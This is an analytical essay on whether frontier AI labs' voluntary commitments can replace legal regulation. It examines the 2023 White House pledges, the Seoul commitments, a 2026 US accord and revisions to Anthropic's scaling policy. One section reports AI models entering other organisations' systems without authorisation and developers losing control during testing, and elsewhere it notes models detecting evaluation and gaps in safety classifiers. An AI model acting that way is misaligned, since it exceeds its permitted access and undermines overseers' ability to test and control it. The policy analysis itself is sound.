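# Can AI developers' ethical commitments replace legal regulation of frontier labs?

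## What commitments promise and what law does

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the list of labs changes as models improve. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples. The label dates from July 2023, when a group of academics, think-tank researchers and industry staff proposed "frontier" as a name for highly capable foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) that could have dangerous abilities. Some of that group later described the choice in Lawfare.

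Frontier AI companies have promised governments, customers and their own staff that they will limit what they build and how others use it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its conduct without being legally required to. Self-regulation is the broader practice of an industry or company writing rules and applying them to itself. Airlines and drug makers also regulate themselves, but they must obey enforceable law as well. The United States has little such law for frontier AI at the federal level. On 29 September 2026, six of the companies signed an accord with President Trump that, as Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, made industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of AI safety failures.

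### Four kinds of commitment

Some commitments are pledges to governments, such as the voluntary ones seven companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. In the September 2026 accord, officially the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, to have an internal team check that monitoring, and to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. They also promised that a board committee would oversee the arrangement. The Free Press Journal printed most of the text in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the signatories and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

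A safety framework is a company's published policy on testing its models for severe risks and responding to each level of risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of the best known. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such a policy. In most of these policies, the company names an ability that would be dangerous, tests its models for it, and ties safeguards to the result. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" threshold in biology, which a model reaches if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Eight of the twelve frameworks contain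 conditions for halting development. Such a promise, to stop training or releasing models if safeguards are inadequate, is called a pause commitment.

Use restrictions are limits that a developer sets, by contract or policy, on what customers may do with its models. In 2018, after employees protested against a US military project called Maven, Google pledged to stop developing AI for weapons or surveillance. The pledge was broader than most use restrictions because it also covered what Google's own engineers would build. Google dropped it early in 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical landscape, as Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon also concerned limits on military customers.

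The last kind of commitment is a duty that a company writes into its charter, its ownership structure or the powers of its board. The September 2026 accord includes a modest version, in which each signatory promised to designate an independent committee of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors. A company could go further and give a body with a public mission the power to appoint directors or stop a release.

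Voluntary commitments differ considerably in legal force. A lab can rewrite its safety framework by posting a new version. A use restriction in a signed contract binds the customer, but the lab can usually waive it. A duty in a corporate charter may bind the directors under company law, but typically only shareholders or other directors can enforce it, and members of the public cannot.

### Six tasks of regulation

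Medical device regulation shows what law does. A patient whose chest scan passes through AI software in an American hospital cannot test that software, and the radiologist has little more ability to do so. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examine the maker's evidence on behalf of both. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares the FDA's regime with five other arrangements for governing AI. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices, about three quarters of them in radiology.

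The regime first sets a standard. A maker must show that its device is safe and effective, using evidence that any qualified reviewer could assess. The FDA, not the maker, decides how much evidence is enough.

Regulation also has to cover every developer. The FDA's requirements apply to each company that wants to sell such a device in the country, including a start-up that has made no pledge. Pledges cover only the companies that sign them. The 2023 White House pledges were narrower still, because those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

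Then someone has to detect breaches. FDA staff review devices before sale, and afterwards manufacturers must report problems, which the agency records in a database of adverse events. Officials also need a way to penalise the faults they find. The FDA can issue recalls, require new labels or withdraw a device's authorisation.

The fifth task is to keep rules binding when they become burdensome. A device maker that has fallen behind a competitor cannot suspend the rules for itself until it catches up. This is harder with software, which changes after sale. The FDA addresses the problem with a Predetermined Change Control Plan, in which the maker and the agency agree in advance which modifications are acceptable and which trigger a new review. The maker can then update its product within limits it cannot change alone, whereas a lab that revises its own safety framework can change the limits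 too.

Finally, regulators answer to the public. The FDA holds its advisory committee meetings in public and publishes summaries of its decisions, and members of Congress can question its officials. Citizens who think the agency has the balance wrong can complain, and they can vote out the elected officials who oversee it.

The tasks depend on one another. Rost borrows the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification for it, and that body can impose consequences. If any one of these conditions is missing, the others lose most of their use. For example, if an auditor finds a breach but can tell only the company that committed it, the company may face few consequences.

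Law does not always perform these tasks well, either. Once a device is on the market, the FDA relies heavily on manufacturers' own reports, and recalls suggest that its reviewers miss some faults before sale. Staff cuts of about 15% have raised doubts about its capacity. Rost notes that by early 2025, some months before the deadline, only three of the European Union's 27 member states had designated both of the national authorities required under the AI Act. A fair comparison considers how companies keep their commitments in practice and how officials enforce the law in practice.

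### Replacement, stopgap and complement

Supporters of voluntary commitments may hold any of three views. The first is that commitments can replace law because they perform the six tasks well enough on their own. The second is that commitments are a useful stopgap until a law covers the same matter. The third is that commitments complement law, with each doing something that the other does badly.

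Some people in Washington support replacing legal regulation with developers' commitments. According to Basu, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the September 2026 accord as a completed job and declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Londono (2026) gave the accord a milder welcome in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, seeing a path toward a standard of self-regulation and calling it in many ways a positive step, but saying that other questions remained unanswered.

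The documents the companies signed, however, mostly describe stopgaps. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended their pledges to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". That same month, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security wrote in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the pledges were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding rules. The 2026 signatories were more guarded, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called the accord "a start".

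Commitments may complement law in several ways. Under existing consumer law, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public. *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that testing done under a pledge leaves records the agency's investigators could use. Wildeford describes another route, through negligence suits. Courts deciding whether a company took reasonable care often look at what similar companies do, so a precaution that starts as a promise and becomes common can become a standard for judging liability. New statutes can also build on company policies. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

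Some companies have themselves asked for legal regulation. In June 2026, one frontier developer proposed writing recent and pending state AI laws into federal law and barring the states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). AI executives also offered the G7 governments a shared process for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer only if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable.

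Evidence that voluntary commitments work as a stopgap can be mistaken for evidence that they can replace law. The Center for Data Innovation, in *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (2023), pointed out that companies and officials can create and refine pledges much faster than legislators can pass laws. That is a good reason to begin with pledges, but not a reason to forgo legislation later. Wildeford defends voluntary commitments in AI by citing airlines, which adopted safety practices voluntarily through their industry associations. But those practices later became the basis for formal rules from the Federal Aviation Administration, so the history supports using commitments as a stopgap and is evidence against replacing law with them.

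A stopgap can also become a replacement without anyone deciding that it should. The 2023 pledges were to run until regulation arrived, but nobody set a date for that. If the pledges make legislators feel less urgency to regulate, they will stay in place longer.

### The argument for replacement

The case for doing without law rarely appears whole. Officials, companies and think tanks supply parts of it, and assembled they run as follows:

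1. Labs know the risks of their models better than anyone else does.
2. Labs have reasons of their own to promise restraint.
3. Outsiders can see whether a lab keeps its promise.
4. The promise survives competition from labs that restrain themselves less.
5. Boards and staff enforce the promise from inside.
6. So law would add little.

The claim about knowledge is the easiest to grant, since labs train the models and see them first. But to justify self-regulation, a defender would also have to show that labs cannot share what they know with a regulator, the way device makers give test results to the FDA. Knowing the size of a risk also doesn't entitle a lab to accept it for other people. An engineer may be the best judge of whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, but how small that chance must be before release depends on what risk strangers should have to bear, which expertise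 in machine learning does not determine.

Labs promise restraint to win customers' trust, keep employees, and avoid lawsuits and public anger. Anyone arguing that commitments can replace regulation would have to show that these motives are strong enough to produce all the restraint that safety requires, including restraint that hurts a lab's business more than the gain in reputation helps it. They would also have to show that the motives do not depend on the prospect of law. Wildeford counts the implicit threat of government action among the things that give a pledge its force. If he is right, a government that rules out legislation weakens the commitments it means to rely on. A lab's fear of negligence suits also depends on law, because the law is what makes the lab liable.

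Martin and Kelly (2026) write in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the development and deployment of frontier models can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Commitments could replace law only if, in practice, auditors could choose what to examine and report what they find, and their tests revealed what matters. Rost contrasts such tests with nuclear inspection, where an inspector can count centrifuges. A test of an AI model can reveal an ability but cannot prove that the model lacks one, and recent models can often detect that they are being tested. Government inspectors would face the same problems, which therefore limit law as well as commitments.

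It also matters who the outsiders are. Contracted auditors and government offices may see much that the public never does. In September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump asking him to publish the voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models. Such official access may help detect breaches, but it does little to make anyone accountable to the public.

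The claims about knowledge and visibility conflict, because the more firmly a defender insists that only the labs understand their models, the harder it is to explain how anyone else could tell whether a promise was kept. Trump defended the 2026 accord by saying, in remarks that Duball quotes, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." If that is true, regulators will struggle, but so will the external auditors whom the accord relies on.

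The argument that commitments can replace law depends most on what labs will do under competition, and that is where it has the least support. Suppose two labs would both be better off if each tested its models for an extra three months. If only one does so, it loses three months of sales to the other. Each would accept the delay if both did, but each also has a reason to be the one that skips it. Wildeford identifies this competition problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Defenders of replacement could show that every lab that matters has made the same promise and can check on the others, or that restraint is profitable even for a lab that practises it alone, because cautious customers reward it. The best evidence would be a record of labs keeping expensive promises while rivals did not. An escape clause, which lets a company loosen its own commitment if, say, a rival does not match it, doesn't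 solve the problem, because a lab can invoke the clause and end its restraint without breaking its word.

Boards and staff can enforce commitments only if they have information, power and some protection from the consequences of using that power. A board would have to learn of a breach in time, have the authority to stop a release, and be willing to do so even if it hurts the company. Employees would also have to know about the breach, be hard enough to replace that management listens, and be able to speak without losing their jobs. Whistleblower laws, which shield employees from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing or danger, can help with the last of these, but anyone who relies on them to argue that commitments can replace law concedes that some law is necessary. Even well-placed employees might also want something different from what the public wants.

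Even if all of this held, defenders would still have to show that law adds little. They have two reasonable points. The first is that existing law already covers some misuse of AI. When a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage voters in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a 1991 statute. But that fine punished a user after the event, while most frontier commitments concern what a developer does before anyone is harmed. The second point is that regulation can go wrong. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act, whose full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters after the 2026 accord that technological advances had overtaken the legislative solutions in an earlier House report on AI. These are real drawbacks,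 but for them to be decisive, defenders would have to show that they outweigh what law contributes, above all in binding the developers that have promised nothing.

### The argument that promises fail when they matter most

Opponents of replacement need not accuse anyone of bad faith. Their argument starts from the structure of a voluntary promise:

1. A lab can withdraw or loosen its promise whenever it chooses.
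2. Rival labs need not make the same promise.
3. Restraint matters most when a model is unusually dangerous, and such a model is often unusually valuable as well.
4. At that point a lab loses most by holding back while others go ahead.
5. So the promise is likeliest to fail when it matters most.

It is close to true by definition that a lab can withdraw a voluntary commitment, but how much withdrawal would hurt the lab is an empirical question. If customers or employees punished it severely, a promise could hold without any law behind it. Wildeford thinks the immediate repercussions are usually minimal. Opponents have to show that he is right in the cases that count, and that danger and commercial value rise together. Sometimes they plainly do, since a model that is good at finding flaws in software is worth money both to the companies that wrote the software and to criminals who want to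 break into it. Other safeguards cost little money, and labs may keep those promises indefinitely. The argument allows for this because it predicts that labs will abandon only the commitments that cost them a lot of money. A long list of kept promises would therefore not refute it unless some of them had been expensive to keep.

Much safety law was passed in response to disasters. Pennsylvania, for example, passed its first dam safety law after a dam at Austin collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. Wildeford worries that an AI failure could be too large for anybody to learn from afterwards. If so, waiting to see whether developers keep their promises is itself risky.

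A separate objection applies even if labs keep every promise. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, complains in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the 2026 accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. "Power does not regulate itself," he writes in *The empty national AI policy framework*, where he argues that the rules should come from democratic institutions answerable to the public. On this view, companies should not set the rules themselves, even if they follow them faithfully. The objection will not persuade someone who cares only about outcomes, but it may be enough on its own for someone who thinks people should have a say in the risks that others impose on them.

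Rost's comparison gives this side limited support. Of the six arrangements Rost rated, voluntary lab commitments did worst, "failing" on four of six criteria, including legitimacy and accountability. But the ratings are one analyst's judgments, and several of the criteria require an outside body with the power to impose consequences, which a voluntary scheme lacks by design. The low ratings therefore reflect what is missing from commitments and don't establish how often labs break their word or how much harm follows when they do.

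The failure of companies' promises does not prove that law would hold, since governments also retreat under pressure. In January 2025, Trump issued an executive order revoking the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements, and the European Union has deferred some obligations under its AI Act. A national law may also leave foreign rivals unregulated, which moves the competition problem from companies to countries. Supporters of regulation can reply that repealing a statute takes a public vote by elected legislators, while a company can loosen its policy in an afternoon. But this reply is weaker for rules that rest on an executive order, which a president can revoke almost as easily as a company can drop a promise.

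## Pledges to governments and how far they were kept

Companies have had more than three years to keep the promises they made to the Biden White House in 2023. A second set followed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the first deadlines under Trump's 2026 accord fall at the end of December. None of the three carries a penalty, so they give some idea of how labs treat promises to governments when no law enforces them.

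### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the White House's AI commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. All sixteen accepted essentially the same eight commitments, set out in a three-page document.

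Two of the commitments concern safety. Companies promised to red-team their models (have staff and outside experts attack a model to find out what harm it can do) and to share what they learn about dangers with governments and one another. Two more, on security, are to guard model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four, meant to build public trust, are to label audio and images that their systems generate, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society such as bias and loss of privacy, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

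The White House changed the scope of the companies' promises between the first two rounds. In July, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could release one model after another without those promises applying. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the pledges. They were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, and Congress has passed no such law, so by their own terms they are still in effect.

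### Sixteen companies and 480 scores

The White House did not set up a system to check whether companies kept their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built one in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House document, and scored all sixteen companies on each. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analyses. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

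One of the 30 indicators comes from the commitment on model weights, in which companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program" to detect employees trying to steal or leak the weights. Anthropic scored one because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme among its security measures. Adobe, Amazon and OpenAI scored zero, although OpenAI did best overall. The note for Adobe was "No relevant evidence found." For Amazon, the researchers found no evidence specific to Nova, its main family of models.

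On average, the companies scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Scores also varied widely from one commitment to another:

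| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

The 17% average for model weights comes from the paper's abstract, but the detailed results give 22.9%. The figures differ because Palantir is given zero for this commitment in one place and full marks in another. With either figure, model weights have the lowest of the eight averages.

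A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they have good reason to keep their safeguards against insider theft private. Apple and Amazon presumably have ways to catch employees who steal trade secrets, but the researchers found no public document applying such measures to the companies' AI models. Some signatories also had few weights to protect, since they mostly do not develop models.

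Secrecy does not explain every zero, though. For each of the three indicators on model weights, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so others could probably have published something without helping anyone steal the weights. Eight of the sixteen companies also scored zero on the commitment to reward people for reporting flaws, and such rewards work only if outsiders know about them.

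The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their pledges. Nobody checked whether Anthropic's insider programme works. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically received all four points for labelling such content, which helps explain the 92%. Without those four indicators, the overall average would be about 47%. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers point out that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

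The pledges are hard to assess largely because of their wording. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about three quarters, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. A promise of "protecting children" does not define what a company should do or what an outsider should look for. Companies have interpreted such pledges in ways that suit them. Meta counted its public releases about its models as sharing information with governments and other companies, and Salesforce cited a reward programme that did not specify whether it covered the company's AI systems.

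The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed what the companies did, because the researchers did not know what each company was doing before it signed or how similar companies that never signed behaved over the same period. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary practices already fitted the commitments better. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them.

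Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Those agreements are more likely to have resulted from the pledges. But the government created the institute after the first companies had signed the pledges, and the institute may have brought about the agreements instead.

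The results only loosely fit the prediction that companies keep easy promises and neglect hard ones. Every company reported its models' abilities, which is easy, but almost none published a paragraph about insider threats, which is also easy. The study measured disclosure, and a company can spend heavily on security that it never describes. An earlier inquiry, which relied on the companies' own answers, had much the same results. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of progress on information sharing and reporting.

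### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Nine of them had also signed the White House pledges. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. A voluntary pledge could thus, at least on paper, cover companies in countries unlikely to agree on a common law.

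The signatories made eight commitments on managing risk, holding themselves accountable and informing outsiders. The central one was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would state in its framework what level of risk it considered intolerable, and it promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The commitment to publish was easier to check than most of what companies had promised the White House, because it required a specific document by a set date.

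Several companies met the deadline, some of them barely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed. Wildeford, writing from Paris during the summit, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, an update to Google DeepMind's, and a progress report from OpenAI. He took these as a sign that the industry was taking its commitments seriously. The timing is better evidence that the pledge influenced companies than anything in the White House scores, because five companies produced their first framework just as the deadline they had accepted ran out.

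Others were late. xAI published a draft in February and said it would revise it within three months, but no final version appeared in that time. METR counted only twelve companies with a framework in 2025, so at least four of the sixteen signatories had none by its count. The commitments included no penalty for missing the date.

The companies also promised in Seoul to hold back a model when their framework requires it, which is harder than publishing the framework. A company can meet the publication deadline with a framework that would hardly ever require it to hold back a model.

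### The 2026 accord

Trump's accord followed several incidents in which developers lost control of their models during testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. OpenAI's involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Duball, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before that hack.

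The accord is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term on the same day, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The accord is two pages long, including a page with signatures. Its four points are the internal controls, the internal team that checks them, the outside auditor and the board committee. The controls are to operate during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and alignment (whether models behave as intended), and should keep models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways. The board committee is to ensure that the company fixes any problems the internal teams and the auditor report.

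The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both the White House and Seoul pledges, are not on the list, and neither is any company from outside the United States.

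The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", which leaves open what happens to a company that never hires an auditor, and his other remarks that day did little to clarify this. Duball notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with trouble, but he was talking about people who use AI for harm. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency best placed to act against a company that misleads the public about its own safeguards. Companies do face some pressure from the courts. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident under a California computer-fraud law, but that suit does not depend on the accord.

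The administration followed up in October. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC, which he had left out in September. Later that month, the task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

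On 3 December, the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates, which the accord had lacked. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance.

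The accord is easier to check than the 2023 commitments because it sets dates, and by February anyone should be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But the dates cover only the first steps. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. And because the minimum standards are internal, a company could set low standards and still have them in place on time.

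### Whether pledges delay law or prepare it

Critics say such pledges do harm even when companies keep them, because the pledges make legislation look unnecessary. This criticism predates the pledges described here. Ben Wagner argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that companies and governments were turning to ethics as an easier alternative to binding rules.

On 29 September 2026, the same day as the voluntary accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, according to Warner's office, whose account appears in Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

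The order of events makes it hard to blame the accord, though, because Congress had been trying to legislate for weeks. In mid-September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

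Those efforts were already failing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published two weeks before the accord, reported that consensus was elusive and that the president still opposed regulation. The next day, Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) judged the window for passing a law before the November elections "essentially shut". The Senate then blocked a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which the Republican John Kennedy had tried to pass by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 29 September, hours before the signing, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the main negotiations had stalled.

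Senators may have held back because they expected a deal between Trump and the companies. To show that, critics would need evidence of what particular senators knew and why they hesitated, and the September reporting points to other causes. Trump's opposition to regulation is the simplest explanation for both events, since it made a law harder to pass and left a voluntary accord as the obvious alternative. The government had decided against regulation before it sought a pledge. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the unveiling, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

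Events in 2023 also count against a general rule that pledges hold back law. Biden's executive order, which imposed mandatory requirements on developers, came three months after the first companies signed. A government that wants binding rules can evidently collect pledges and write rules in the same year. If it doesn't want binding rules, it can cite a pledge instead. That may matter more in 2027 than it did in September 2026, because legislators who ask for a bill will now be told that auditors are at work.

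Defenders of pledges respond that voluntary commitments prepare the way for law. Wildeford describes a sequence: individual companies write internal policies, governments and industry agree on broad goals, workable practices spread until they become the norm, and legislators make them binding if too few companies follow them. He thinks it is crucial to show that a practice works voluntarily before making it law, because rules written in advance for a poorly understood technology can easily backfire. For example, legislators in 2023 would have had to guess what counted as adequate red-teaming.

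This is a good argument for pledges that produce information, and the three pledges differ a lot in how much they produced. The 2023 commitments produced little because nobody had to report on them. Lawmakers can mostly learn about drafting from them, since a phrase that two researchers with the same documents could not score alike would be no clearer in a statute. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments fit each company's business and include a specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had reached it. They also recommend public reports, for example six months after signing. The Seoul commitments did better because they produced a set of published frameworks that anyone could compare, and some legislatures have since built on them.

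Legislators could learn more from the 2026 accord than from either of its predecessors. Six companies will try external audits of frontier models at about the same time, which would show what an auditor needs to see, how long an audit takes and what it costs. But the auditors will report to committees of the companies' own boards, and none of the accord's four points requires anyone to publish the findings. If the reports stay with the boards, Congress will learn little from the trial about auditing frontier models.

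Wildeford raises the other difficulty, time, against his own case. Aviation had decades to turn voluntary practice into law, while AI systems have gone from random guessing to superhuman performance on some tasks in two or three years. It took two years to learn a lesson about wording from the White House commitments, and a rule written after a trial that long may apply to models that nobody uses any more.

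## Company safety policies and how they are rewritten

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times, most recently in July 2026. The revisions show how one company treated its own rules as its models came closer to posing the dangers those rules describe.

### From threshold to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four capability thresholds, which are the dangerous abilities a framework names. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns models in a position to commit serious sabotage, and one concerns models that greatly speed up research, above all AI research. A model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of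 catastrophic damage and use it.

Staff then test whether the model has the ability. Version 1.0 of the policy specified some of the testing in advance. Since version 2.0, staff have had to argue, using whatever evidence seems best, that a model is still far enough from the threshold. Anthropic's reason was that tests chosen beforehand can miss new risks or be too cautious. But outsiders can more easily check whether a company ran a named test than whether its argument was good enough.

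Tests also understate a model's abilities if staff don't try hard to draw them out. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations in the policy's first year left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company also finished one round of tests three days late. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and in the next version of the policy it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six.

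Anthropic requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for a model past the lower weapons threshold. They include classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), limits on who can be exempted from that screening, rewards for outsiders who find ways around it, and security against theft of the model weights. Such safeguards can fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company had just disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it had previously missed.

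In the last step, Anthropic's experts draft a risk assessment, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board. The assessment needs approval from both bodies only if the company's case rests largely on the argument that rivals' models would impose much of the risk anyway.

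The chief executive and the same officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI blog post by Williams and Freund, quotes the one exception. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. That description would not have covered a competitor that was merely careless.

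Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise but made the exception much broader. Williams and Freund describe a new footnote saying that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards. An ordinary commercial rival could now trigger the exception by releasing its next model. Anthropic said that it would then also press the US government to regulate.

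A smaller change followed on 14 May 2025, when version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that few employees would be able to steal a model and that users who got past its safeguards were the greater danger. That may be right, but the company relaxed the requirement eight days before it first put the standard into force.

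Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It also divided the rest of the policy into things Anthropic would do regardless of what its rivals did and things it recommended for the whole industry.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing if safeguards fall short | Promised, with an escape clause | Dropped, except in some cases that depend on rivals |
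| ASL-3 protections | Promised, with the same escape clause | Promised whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Promised for more capable models | Recommended for the industry |
| Argument that risks from automated AI research are acceptable | Promised | Recommended for the industry |
| Published risk assessments | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report on overall risk every three to six months |
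| Public list of safety goals | None | A Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are not "hard commitments" |

The company also kept an anonymous channel for staff to report violations and a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures.

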